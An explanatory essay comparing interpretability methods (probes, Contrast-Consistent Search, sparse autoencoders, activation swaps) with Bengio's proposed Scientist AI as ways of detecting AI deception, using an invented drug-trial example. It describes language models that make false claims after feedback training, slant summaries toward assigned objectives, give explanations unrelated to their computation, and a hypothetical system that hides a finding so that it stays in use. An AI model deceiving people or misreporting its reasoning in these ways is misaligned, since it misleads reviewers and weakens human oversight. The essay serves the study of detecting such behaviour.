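# Written explanations and direct readings of a network: which leaves more room for deception

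## Two ways to find out what an AI system has concluded

AI systems now analyse data for people who could not do the analysis themselves. Those people need some way to learn what the system has concluded and why. The system can write an explanation, in ordinary language or in formulas, or researchers can record the numbers it computes while it works and try to infer the conclusion from them. The process that picks the words of an explanation may favour some conclusions over others. Recording the internal numbers avoids that process, but researchers then need a method to interpret them, and the method can be wrong. Researchers who worry about AI systems deceiving people disagree about which approach deserves more trust.

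### A drug trial with a faulty meter

Suppose a hospital tests a new blood-pressure drug on 400 patients, giving half the drug and half a placebo. Nurses measure almost all of the treated patients with one meter, on the east ward, and almost all of the placebo patients with another, on the west ward. Over eight weeks, the average reading falls by about 8 mmHg in the treated group and barely changes in the placebo group. The drug does nothing. The readings fall because the east-ward meter is drifting and reads 1 mmHg lower each week. But the doctors deciding whether the hospital will adopt the drug conclude that it works.

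The hospital gives all the records to an AI system. The records contain enough to find the fault, because twelve placebo patients happened to have their readings taken in the east ward and ten treated patients in the west. The reviewers looked only at the group averages.

To explain the fall, the system needs a theory with latent causes, which are unobserved things that a theory assumes in order to account for what people observed. Here every reading R is the sum of two quantities that no one recorded, the patient's true pressure P and the meter's error E. A change in the readings is therefore ΔR = ΔP + ΔE, and a fall of 8 points does not show how much each quantity changed. Under the drug theory, P fell by 8 in everyone who took the pills and E did not change, while under the drift theory, E fell by 8 on the east ward and P did not change.

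| Patients | Drug theory predicts | Drift theory predicts | Recorded change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 treated, east ward | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| 188 placebo, west ward | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 placebo, east ward | 0 | −8 | −8 |
| 10 treated, west ward | −8 | 0 | 0 |

The two theories agree about 378 of the patients. Only the other 22 can separate them.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes theories of this sort as causal models, which are collections of statements, some observed and some latent, with a record of which directly cause which. In its example, it may be easy to work out how likely the grass is to be wet if it is raining. Working out how likely rain is, given wet grass, is harder, because one has to weigh rain against every other cause, including ones that nobody has mentioned, such as a sprinkler. The reviewers faced a problem of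 the second sort and left out a cause that nobody had mentioned.

### What the system computes and what it writes

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through many layers of simple arithmetic. In each layer, every unit, or neuron, multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the total. The results are the network's activations. After training, the weights stay the same from one input to the next while the activations change, so any conclusion about this particular trial would have to show up in the activations. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights in small steps until the output improves by some chosen measure; engineers do not write them by hand. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei (2025), who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes the result as vast matrices of billions of numbers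 and quotes his co-founder Chris Olah's remark that such systems are "grown more than they are built".

A language model is a network that takes in text, encoded as numbers, and outputs a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. A program picks one of these words or pieces, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A written theory of the blood-pressure trial would take several hundred such picks. This procedure doesn't require the text to list what the activations contained.

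A person also can't open the network and look up what it has concluded about the meter. *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2024) describes a model's internal state as "a long list of numbers" without a clear meaning. It reports that each concept is spread across many neurons and each neuron helps represent many concepts, so no single number stands for "the meter has drifted".

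There is still reason to think the system contains something of the sort. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. If a thief tampers with the camera so that it still shows a diamond, and the system correctly predicts that footage, its computation must somehow take the tampering into account. Similarly, a hospital system that correctly predicts another one-point drop in next week's reading for a placebo patient on the east ward must compute something that stands in for the meter's drift, even if its report never mentions a meter. Information that a system uses in its predictions but does not state is called latent knowledge. It is harder to judge how much latent knowledge the hospital system would have, because a rule as crude as "east-ward readings fall by a point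 a week" would predict next week's number just as well without containing any information about meters.

### What an author can do with a text

The author of a text is whoever or whatever determines its statements and their wording. The term does not imply intention, and it includes language models.

The system's report could leave the reviewers still believing in the drug by stating something false: "The drug lowers blood pressure by 8 points." It could also do so with a true sentence that omits the twelve awkward placebo patients: "Readings among treated patients fell by 8 points, with no comparable change in the placebo group." Or it could leave nothing out but mention, three paragraphs after the good news, that "a dozen placebo patients also had somewhat lower readings, as one often sees in trials of this size".

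Plain falsehoods are the easiest of these to count. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested language models as shopping assistants, giving them data on whether a product had the feature the customer wanted. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people rate highly. When the data showed that the feature was missing, Llama-3-8b, a small model, claimed the product had it 11.8% of the time before this training and 67.9% after. When the data did not cover the feature, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The probabilities the model gave to multiple-choice answers suggest that its estimates of the facts had worsened far less, so its claims no longer reflected those estimates.

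Liang and colleagues also use an older word, paltering, for literally true statements that mislead, such as praise for a fund's strong past returns that omits its high risk. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tests only for this kind of distortion. Each of its 160 scenarios describes someone facing a decision and gives three facts in favour and three against, all stipulated to be true. Twelve model configurations summarised the six facts twice, once under a neutral instruction and once in a role with an objective, such as raising enrolment. The second instruction specified the objective but not how to achieve it.

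The models hardly ever dropped a fact. The largest shift in favour of the objective, in Llama 3.1 8B, was a net difference of one fact in about every eleven scenarios, and GPT-5.4 showed none. Order and wording changed more. Depending on the model, the favourable fact came before the unfavourable one 4 to 17 percentage points more often. A score for wording that helps the objective, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose by 0.15 to 0.30. For example, a summary might say "just $8,900" where the source gives a maximum of $8,900. A fact-checker who compared such a summary with the records line by line would find little to correct.

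Those scores describe the texts but don't measure whether they change anyone's mind. Medicine has some evidence on that, from write-ups of trials much like the invented one. Lazarus, Haneef and colleagues (2015), in *Classification and prevalence of spin in abstracts of non-randomized studies*, define spin as reporting, "either intentional or unintentional", that makes a treatment look better than the results show. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* covers 93 trials whose main result was not statistically significant, and found spin in 57% of the abstracts. In a randomised experiment by Boutron and colleagues, described in the review *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, cancer researchers who saw abstracts with spin rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial than those who saw abstracts without it (95% confidence interval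 0.07 to 1.35). The effect may be slight or considerable, but it appeared among specialists judging reports in their own field.

### A measurement has no author but needs a reader

The number on the east-ward meter came from air in a cuff and an ageing sensor. Nobody composed it, and nothing in the process selected it for its effect on the reviewers. It still misled them, because they inferred that it depended only on the patients, when it also depended on the meter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* mentions a simpler case, a white object that looks red in a certain light.

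Activations are like the number on the display in that a program can copy them exactly and the network does not phrase them for anybody. The likeness applies only to how they are recorded, because training shapes activations as well as text. People can't understand raw activations directly, so they need a reader, which is any method that turns activations into a claim people can use.

One of the simplest readers is a probe, a small classifier that detects a single property. To build one for the hospital, researchers would collect past trials in which engineers had later tested the meters, run the records of each through the AI system and save the activations. They would then fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that the score

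1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b)),

where a is the list of activations, comes out near 1 for the trials with faulty meters and near 0 for the rest. On the new trial the probe might give 0.93, and the researchers would announce that the network represents the meter as faulty.

That announcement depends on several of their decisions. They chose to look for faulty meters, so the probe would not have shown whether the pharmacy had mislabelled the pills. They also chose the past trials, and if the trials with faulty meters happened to have the longest records, the probe may have learned to detect long records instead. Even a sound score of 0.93 measures only resemblance to earlier cases, and concluding what the network represents takes a further inference.

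Other methods of direct reading search the activations for recurring patterns, called features, that match some concept, without starting from a specific question. According to Amodei, Anthropic found more than 30 million features in one mid-sized model, and he thinks even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more. No team of people could label so many, so the company had an AI system write the descriptions, and a reading that otherwise has no author then relies partly on text an AI wrote.

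### Deception and misleading output

The reviewers' false belief could come from a written report, a meter or a probe, and not all of these would be deception. Deception is causing a false belief in order to get something. Misleading output is output that causes a false belief for any reason.

The first definition is close to how AI researchers use the word. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of examples and risks, defines deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs in others" to achieve some outcome other than telling the truth. This definition is based on regular patterns of behaviour and leaves open whether a system has beliefs and desires. *AI Deception* (2025), a later survey with the same main title, uses a narrower definition, in which the outcome must benefit the system itself. Philosophers disagree about how to define deception. Many require an intention to deceive, and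 they use "mislead" for causing a false belief, whether or not it is intended.

Suppose the AI system wrote, "The drug lowers blood pressure." If the hospital had left the wards out of the records, no analysis could have told the two theories apart, and the system might have written that sentence as its best estimate. The sentence would then be misleading but not deceptive. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines honesty in a way that allows for such errors. An honest predictor's answers do not depend on what the answers will bring about, but they can be wrong where data are scarce or the starting assumptions are poor. If the system instead had the wards, computed the drift, and wrote the sentence anyway because hospitals keep using systems whose reports they like, then it deceived the reviewers, who would see the same sentence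 in both cases.

People can also deceive with measurements by staging them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who packs a bag as though for a holiday in order to catch a thief. A drug salesman who loosened the meter's sensor would be deceiving people in much the same way.

There are three positions on how to find out what such a system has concluded. Amodei argues for reading the network directly, because questioning a system is an unreliable way to find out whether it deceives. Bengio and colleagues prefer explicit theories written by a "Scientist AI", a system that explains data and has no stake in whether anyone believes its explanations. Others doubt both methods because, as Christiano and colleagues point out, a component that learns from human-labelled examples to report what a network has computed may instead learn to report what a person would conclude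 from the visible evidence. In the hospital example, that person would conclude that the drug works.

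## The case for reading the network directly

A hospital that suspected its AI system of hiding the drifting meter could start by asking it. Amodei grants that people can learn something by asking, but he compares it to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. If the system slants its reports because hospitals keep the systems whose reports they like, the same habit would affect its answer. He wants a test closer to a brain scan, with a high chance of catching tendencies to lie or seek power as well as more ordinary faults. In 2025 he bet that researchers would have one within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed for interpretability, the study of how networks work inside, to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

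Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) made an earlier version of the argument in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They proposed a method that sets aside a model's outputs and searches its activations for what the model represents as true.

### Nobody grades the activations

Burns and colleagues argue that a model trained to imitate human writing will pick up common misconceptions, and that a model trained on people's ratings may write falsehoods the raters can't detect. They blame the training objective for both faults, not a lack of ability, so they doubt that larger models will be free of them. In the hospital, reviewers who have seen only the group averages would give high marks to "the drug lowers blood pressure", and training the system on those marks would strengthen whatever weights led to such sentences. Asking the system to write out its reasoning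 may not help, because models can reason internally while writing innocuous-looking steps, according to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026).

Training does not score activations and changes them only to improve the output, so they are by-products of computing the answer. Amodei observes that nothing in this process makes them understandable to humans, which is why they are so hard to read. But the process also does not favour activations that would give a reader a good impression.

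A model's written explanation can be wrong even when nobody has a motive to mislead. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers had Claude, the company's language model, add 36 and 59. Inside the network they found two parallel computations, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. When they asked Claude how it got 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. They suggest that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but learned to do arithmetic separately, with no such text to copy.

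The next step is the reasoning behind latent knowledge, that an output can depend on a fact only if something inside the network carries it. A short proof makes this exact. Suppose two versions of the hospital's records differ only in the twelve placebo patients on the east ward. In one version their readings fell by 8 points, and in the other they stayed level. From the first the system forecasts a further fall for these patients, and from the second it forecasts none. A network computes each layer's activations from earlier ones, so one can write

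output = g(h(x)),

where x is the input, h(x) is all the activations at some layer, and g is everything the later layers do. If h(x) were the same for both versions, the forecasts would be the same too. They differ, so the activations must differ, and this holds at every layer between the records and the forecast.

The proof is sound, but it shows only that the activations differ, and a person might still be unable to find the difference. It also covers only facts that affect some output. Deliberately concealed facts usually do, because a system that words its report to avoid the awkward patients has to take them into account. Burns and colleagues similarly argue that an AI playing Diplomacy, a board game in which players gain by lying to each other, might learn to lie in ways that are hard to detect and still represent internally whether it is lying. But a system that had only learned never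 to mention wards in any report would not need to represent the drift.

### Fitting and scoring a probe

The simplest way to look for the faulty meter is with a probe, which turns the weighted sum w·a + b of the activations into a score p between 0 and 1. Real lists of activations have thousands of entries, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the fitted weights are w = (1.2, −0.8, 0.5) and b = −1.0, and the new trial produces the activations a = (2.0, −1.0, 0.8). Then w·a = 2.4 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 3.6, adding b gives 2.6, and p is 0.93.

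For each past trial used to fit the weights, the penalty is −ln p if the meter was faulty and −ln(1 − p) if it was sound. A score of 0.93 therefore gets a penalty of 0.07 if the engineers found a fault and 2.7 if they didn't, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. The procedure adjusts w and b, but not the network itself, until the average penalty stops falling.

A probe with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred trials by chance, so researchers test it on trials they held back. With 200 past trials, they might fit the probe on 120 and count how often a score above 0.5 coincides with a real fault in the other 80. A probe that passes this test can still score too high on the ward if faults are rarer there. If half of the past trials had faulty meters but only one in twenty new trials does, the probe's starting odds of a fault are nineteen times too high, and a score of 0.93 should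 be lowered to about 0.41.

Direct reading appeals to its supporters because the engineers got the labels by opening the meters, without relying on reviewers' opinions or the system's reports. The probe can therefore return a high score on a trial whose report never mentions a meter. It is less clear whether probes do better in practice than a second system that reads only the text, and *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes the direct comparisons as mixed.

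Researchers often limit probes to a weighted sum because a more powerful classifier might work out something from the activations that the network itself never worked out. Its success would then be weaker evidence about the network. But a weighted sum can pick out only one direction, meaning one fixed pattern of proportions among the activations. *Telling FIBS* cites evidence that models represent different kinds of deception along many directions at once, which would call for richer probes.

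### A probe without labels

Often nobody can check the true answer. Burns and colleagues wanted a method for questions no human could answer, so they replaced human labels with the logical requirement that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, turns each yes-or-no question into two texts. For the hospital, one would be "Is the east-ward meter faulty? Yes" and the other the same question with "No". The researchers run both through the network and record the activations. Because the two texts differ in their last word, a probe could learn to detect just that word. To prevent this, they subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts.

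They then fit a probe of the usual form, but with a different penalty. If the probe gives the "Yes" text a probability p⁺ of being true and the "No" text p⁻, the penalty for that question is

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. With that term alone, the probe could output 0.5 for everything, so the second term is small only when one of the two probabilities is close to zero.

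| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The final answer averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. In the top row the average is 0.85, so the probe classifies the meter as faulty. A probe that got every answer backwards could satisfy both terms of the penalty just as well, so the penalty doesn't settle which end of the scale means "true". In their tests the researchers used whichever of the two readings was more accurate, though they also sketch a way to decide without labels.

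Across five language models and ten sets of questions, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers averaged 67.2% after a correction for leaning towards one option, and an ordinary probe with labels reached 83.7%. The result most relevant to the argument came from putting a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, which cut the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9% while the probe stayed above 80%. This is only suggestive, because the wrong answers did not throw off most of the models. The researchers also found much the same behaviour when the preceding answers were correct, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop. They did not test any model that was lying.

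The method also assumes that truth is the most prominent thing left once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that this need not be the case.

### Finding features nobody asked about

Anthropic found its millions of features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that doesn't need a question to start from. The tool has to deal with the mixing of concepts across neurons. Amodei calls this mixing superposition, and it lets a network express more concepts than it has neurons. Suppose there are two neurons and three concepts, each with its own direction: "meter" at (1, 0), "pills" at (−0.5, 0.87) and "patients" at (−0.5, −0.87). If the neurons' activations are (−1, 1.74), that could be "pills" alone at strength 2. It could also be "meter" at 1, "pills" at 3 and "patients" at 1, because the three directions cancel out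 when added in equal amounts. Infinitely many other combinations give the same activations.

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network trained to find explanations of activations that use few ingredients. Researchers train it on activations from a very large number of texts. Its first half turns a list of activations into a much longer list of strengths, nearly all of them zero. Its second half multiplies each strength by a direction and adds up the results, which should approximately reproduce the original activations. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty that rises with the strengths. A larger penalty leaves fewer nonzero strengths but makes the reconstruction less accurate. The approach makes sense only if most concepts are absent from most texts, which seems a fair assumption for concepts such as pharmacies and blood-pressure meters.

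A feature, in this method, is one of those directions. It comes without a name, and people label it by looking at the texts where it is strongest. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers also use "feature" for the thing in the world that the direction stands for, and that confusing the two causes trouble. Suppose the autoencoder found a direction that was strong on most trials with faulty meters. That would not settle whether it stands for "faulty meter", "east ward" or "readings that fall steadily", because all three names might fit the same trials.

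### Changing an activation and watching the output

Researchers can narrow down the candidate interpretations of a pattern by deleting it, strengthening it or replacing it with another, and seeing whether the output changes accordingly. When Anthropic strengthened the pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

Replacing a pattern is more informative, because researchers can predict a specific new answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes such a test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Claude model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin", and its activations include a pattern for Texas along the way. When the researchers swapped that pattern for California's, the answer became "Sacramento". If the model had memorised the answer,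 it would not have used the Texas pattern, and the swap should have changed nothing.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares a pattern that merely records a decision to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. The researchers used a different tool to find patterns. For every word in the model's vocabulary, they estimated which change in the activations would make the model more likely to produce that word at some later point, on average over a thousand texts. To swap two patterns, they measured how much of each the activations contained, exchanged the two amounts and left the rest unchanged. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answered "8". After the researchers swapped the patterns for "spider" and "ant", it answered "6", although neither animal is named in the question.

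The hospital's researchers could do the same by changing the pattern their probe detects from "faulty" to "sound" and asking for next week's forecast for a placebo patient on the east ward. If the forecast moves from a one-point fall to no change, the network uses the pattern as they thought. If it is still a one-point fall, the probe may have found something that only tends to accompany faulty meters, such as long records.

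A direct reading may find a pattern that the network uses for a different task. In one of Anthropic's tests, researchers replaced the model's internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while it was reading a Spanish passage. The model then named the language as French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, offered Victor Hugo. When told only to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. Similarly, if a pattern for "faulty" had no effect on a network's forecast, the network's report might still depend on it, so researchers would have to test both.

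### What the argument needs

Probes, autoencoders and swaps all need the network to represent the fact in a form that the method can find. Burns and colleagues give two conditions for this. The model must be able to judge whether a statement is true, and it must actually do so as it processes the text. They admit that it isn't clear when both hold. Williams and colleagues explain that different autoencoder settings split the same activations into more or fewer features, and that researchers have no principled way to choose between them. Tracing a whole computation is harder still. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to understand their results for a prompt of a few dozen words, and even on short prompts their method captured only a fraction of the computation.

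An ordinary probe also needs labels, so someone has to be able to check the answers. People often can't do that for the questions they would most like an AI system to help with. Researchers then have to train the probe on cases they can check and hope it carries over to the rest, or rely on something like the consistency requirement.

The by-product argument holds only if nobody has trained the activations to suit the reader. Amodei compares interpretability to an exam that developers withhold during training so that it stays "uncontaminated by the training process". He advises companies to be very hesitant about training a production model on the results of their scans, since they could then learn little from a clean scan. He adds that repeatedly using scans to decide what to change also leaks the exam, though more slowly. Activations can still change when the scan is kept out of training.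 In their 2026 work, Anthropic's researchers trained a model only on what it would say if someone interrupted it to ask for its reflections, and its internal patterns changed as well.

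## The case for explicit theories from a system with no stake in being believed

Methods for reading a network directly leave the hospital's AI system as it is and are meant to let reviewers avoid relying on its report. Bengio and colleagues would replace the system. They attribute the danger of a written explanation to what its author gains from being believed, so they propose a system that gains nothing. Reviewers would still have to check its report for mistakes, but they could stop worrying about flattery and salesmanship.

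### Where the motives come from

Language models learn from texts that people wrote, and people write to sell things, win arguments and protect themselves. A model that predicts such texts well has to reproduce how those goals shape the writing, and a prompt can make it write like any of these people. Training on human approval then also rewards the model for pleasing people.

Telling the model to make only true statements doesn't help much. As Bengio and colleagues pointed out in 2025, people who receive that instruction sometimes lie or make mistakes, so an accurate prediction of what they write next will sometimes be a false statement. Imitation also leads a model to express the wrong degree of confidence. It may copy a football pundit who hedges to protect his reputation, or a fan who knows little but is certain that the team with the star player will win.

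Their 2026 paper calls the result implicit agency, goal-directed behaviour that designers never specified and may not be able to detect in what the system states. In their account, agency requires intelligence, goals and ways of acting on the world. They argue that removing any one of these would prevent most ways people could lose control of an AI system. They want to keep the intelligence, so the Scientist AI is supposed to have no goals and only one action, reporting probabilities.

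Scientist AI is not meant to resemble a real scientist. The nonprofit LawZero, where Bengio is scientific director, points out in *The Case for Scientist AI* that human scientists have politics and allegiances, and that Oppenheimer was said to be a skilled manipulator. LawZero compares the system's central component to a network of theories that people can query.

### Theories first, answers second

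The 2025 design has two parts. A world model writes causal theories that would explain the data and weights each one by its posterior probability, which is higher for theories that are simple and fit the data well. An inference machine then takes a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability that the answer is right, averaged over the theories according to their weights. It keeps no memory from one question to the next.

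Suppose a doctor asks how likely it is that a placebo patient on the east ward will read about a point lower next week. The drift theory makes this 90% likely and the drug theory 10%. If the drift theory has a weight of 0.95 and the drug theory 0.05, the answer is

0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86.

If the hospital had deleted the records of the 22 patients who distinguish the two theories, and the theories were equally simple, each would get a weight of 0.5 and the answer would be 0.5. The doctor could at least see from this that the records don't show which theory is right. Ordinary training can produce a network that relies entirely on one of two theories that fit equally well. A network that relied on the drug theory would answer 0.1.

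These are probabilities that a statement is true, whereas a language model computes probabilities of words. It might give "the meter is drifting" a low probability because there are many other ways to write the same thing, or because people rarely write about meters. Probabilities of statements can also be multiplied along an argument. If the meter is drifting with probability 0.95, and a drifting meter would lower next week's reading with probability 0.9, then the probability of both is about 0.86. Multiplying the probabilities of the words in an argument gives only the probability that someone would write it.

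Bengio and colleagues separate the world model from the inference machine because they think it is much easier to describe how the world works than to answer questions about it. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing Go well takes a large neural network. The world model would therefore need fairly little real data, and it could then generate as many artificial cases as the available computers allow for the inference machine to practise on. The split also means that people need to understand only the theories, so the inference machine can be as opaque as any other network.

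### Why the theories should be readable

Part of their argument comes from the preference for short theories. In their scheme, each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its prior probability. If two theories fit the records equally well and one is 20 bits shorter, it ends up about a million times more probable. The world model could in principle propose a theory that consists of another neural network's weights, but this would be a last resort because such a theory would be enormously long.

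Theories also have to be usable with limited computing power. The equations of quantum physics apply to molecules, but nobody can use them to compute a large molecule's behaviour exactly, so chemists use rougher theories. Biologists study larger systems and use even rougher ones. The authors expect their system to favour theories at a convenient level of detail for the same reason. In the blood-pressure trial, it might use "the meter reads one point lower each week" rather than a model of the sensor's electronics.

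Finally, a causal theory has separate parts, so a reviewer could question the part about the meter without following the part about the drug. The sparse autoencoders in the previous section produce directions that people have to name afterwards, whereas the Scientist AI's theories would already consist of statements. The authors cite science as evidence that readable theories can predict well if people have simulators or other tools to work out what the theories imply.

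This is a reasonable argument, but a short theory isn't necessarily readable. Scientific theories are readable partly because people wrote them for other people. A machine searching for the shortest account of the data might find a formula whose terms match no concept anyone has. A theory's length also depends on the language it is written in, and the authors treat the choice of language as an open question. They argue that their approach could predict at least as well as a single large network while being much easier to interpret, but they give no experiments to support this.

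### The 2026 version

The 2026 paper reorganises the system. The component that writes explanations no longer decides how probable they are.

| Task | 2025 design | 2026 design |
|---|---|---|
| Propose explanations | World model | Explainer |
| Decide how probable they are | World model | Predictor |
| Answer questions | Inference machine | Predictor, with or without the Explainer |
| Withhold risky answers | A second copy of the system | Guardrail, using the Predictor |

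Before any training, a step called contextualisation sorts the raw data. Most text becomes a communication act, a record that someone claimed something at a certain time and place. A journal article in favour of the drug would enter the data as "these researchers wrote that the drug lowers blood pressure", which is true whether or not the drug works. A separate form called factual syntax is for measurements, proofs and hypotheses about the world itself. The hospital's data would have to be sorted carefully, because "the east-ward meter displayed 142" is a fact, whereas "the patient's pressure was 142" assumes that the meter works.

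The Predictor then learns to estimate the probability of any statement, given any other statements as context. It can answer directly, which the authors compare to intuition, or it can use the Explainer. The Explainer proposes a small set of unobserved statements that bear on the question, such as "the east-ward meter is drifting", and may arrange them in a chain or a graph. The Predictor estimates how likely each statement is to be true and how the statements affect the answer. The system can repeat this with several sets of statements, average the results, and give the user the statements along with the estimated probability.

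Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as "a computational-efficiency device, not an independent source of truth". No one could average over every possible explanation, so the Explainer picks out some worth considering. They compare its output to a proof sketch, which can make a mathematician more confident in a conjecture than a first impression would.

### What an unsupported rationale costs

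Suppose the Predictor's direct answer to "the drug lowers blood pressure" is 0.90, and the Explainer offers a reason to dismiss the awkward patients: "The twelve placebo patients on the east ward improved by chance." Call the conclusion y and the reason z. The Predictor gives z a probability of 0.9. It gives y a probability of 0.3 if z is true and 0.05 if z is false. The 0.3 is low because the ten treated patients on the west ward did not improve, and luck among the placebo patients doesn't explain that. By the rules of probability, the answer should be

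0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.275.

The reason sounds plausible, and the Predictor even rates it as probably true, but it doesn't support a probability of 0.90 for the conclusion. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective, or loss, that reaches zero only when every answer equals its posterior probability, so a mismatch like this one raises the loss. They don't specify the exact formula, but if the loss were the squared difference between the answer and the posterior, it would be 0.39 here.

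Training could close the gap by lowering the 0.90. It could also raise the 0.3 to 0.99, which would make a weak reason look strong. But the Predictor would then fit the records of the ten treated patients on the west ward badly, and that poor fit would raise the loss instead. Reviewers who had seen only the group averages might have rewarded the same rationale.

This is the authors' best answer to the problem of explanations that have nothing to do with how a system reached its conclusion. When Claude described carrying the 1, nothing in its description had to affect the sum, but when the Scientist AI answers through the Explainer, it calculates the answer from the probabilities of the statements it shows the user. Training would not favor a statement that doesn't help make predictions accurate.

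The protection depends on the data, however. Without the 22 patients, nothing in the records would count against the drug, and only the preference for simple theories would hold the Predictor back. The protection also depends on what the Explainer proposes. Bengio and colleagues require it to consider whether a claim is true whenever someone in the data has made it, but nobody at the hospital had claimed that the meter was faulty, so the Explainer would have to come up with the idea itself. Training should encourage this, since the idea makes those 22 patients' records much easier to predict, but the requirement doesn't guarantee it.

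### Numbers without reasons

The finished explanation contains several statements, each with a probability. A reader might reasonably ask where the 0.9 for "improved by chance" came from. The Predictor's network produced it directly. The reader could ask for an explanation of that number and would get more statements with more numbers. The 2025 paper makes this kind of questioning a design goal and compares it to scientists reviewing one another's work. But at some point the reader has to stop asking and accept a number that has no written justification.

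Bengio and colleagues expect that the inference machine's direct answers "will generally remain uninterpretable", and they think the same is true of human experts. A physicist who knows the equations for flowing water still judges by eye where a stream will go, and may not be able to explain how. The comparison makes the limitation seem less strange but doesn't remove it. People trust the physicist's judgment because they have seen it be right many times, and they would need a similar record to trust the Predictor, especially on questions where nobody can check the answer.

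The 2026 paper also concedes that non-verbal representations inside the network might contain beliefs that the Explainer can never express as statements, and that the design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Its standard for a cautious Predictor concerns only the answers, so a Predictor could pass while its inner layers contained conclusions that it never reported. The paper argues that a hidden goal would have to show up either in the explanations or in a coordinated pattern of wrong answers, and that training is very unlikely to produce such a pattern. That argument addresses safety, but the hospital might still end up with a harmless Predictor whose activations reflected the drift more clearly than anything it wrote.

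### Deciding what to release

Ordinary program code called the scaffold, not the Predictor, controls who sees the Predictor's answers. The scaffold puts questions to the Predictor and applies a guardrail to each answer. The guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of some harm the designers have specified, both if the system releases the answer and if it withholds it. If releasing the answer raises the risk too much, the user gets a symbol meaning "no prediction".

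The comparison uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the harm happens and the probability that it doesn't. Suppose that releasing an answer would raise the chance of harm from 0.1% to 0.5%. The odds would rise about fivefold and the log-odds by 1.6. With a threshold of 1, the system would withhold the answer even though the harm remains unlikely. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would. The guardrail estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the user gets no prediction.

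The guardrail takes consequences into account, which may seem odd in a system that is supposed to have no interest in them. The authors distinguish the code, where anyone can inspect the rule, from the Predictor's training, which must never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers. They call this requirement consequence-invariance. When reviewers find an answer missing, the reason could therefore be a rule about harm rather than the Predictor's uncertainty.

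### Can anyone build it?

The 2026 paper sets out requirements and arguments but doesn't describe a working system. It states what contextualisation must achieve but gives no algorithm for it, and it leaves the training objective open. The claims about accuracy hold in the limit of unlimited data and computing power. The authors label their less formal steps as claims and assumptions. The argument depends heavily on two of the assumptions, that facts about the world, and not just facts about who said what, will dominate the best explanations of the data, and that the Predictor will understand statements as people intend them.

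Contextualisation looks like a large job. Someone has to convert a corpus comparable to the training data of a modern language model into records of who claimed what, where and when, and only a program could do that at the necessary scale. The obvious candidate is an existing language model, which might introduce some errors of its own. Bengio and colleagues expect occasional mistakes and would handle them with data checks and more cautious answers. They also acknowledge that an attack on the program doing the conversion could get past these defences.

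The authors want to train the Predictor from scratch instead of converting an existing model, because a model that has learned to imitate people may keep the habits they are trying to avoid. They argue that the Predictor could in principle match a language model's predictions with the same data and computing power, since contextualisation adds information without removing any, but they haven't tested this.

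Similar methods have a mixed record. Systems that learn with an explicit model of their environment dominate in games, where people can supply the rules. According to the 2025 paper, they have generally done worse when they have to learn the rules themselves, as the Scientist AI would. At the time, researchers had tried the proposed methods for sampling theories only on short theories in narrow fields, with networks far smaller than the leading models.

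Searching for theories is also hard. The authors compare it to looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter, which gives the height of any spot you reach but can't show you the next peak. They suggest starting the system with every theory scientists have already proposed, so that it doesn't overlook known ideas. But in the hospital, where nobody had thought of the meter, the system would have to find that theory itself.

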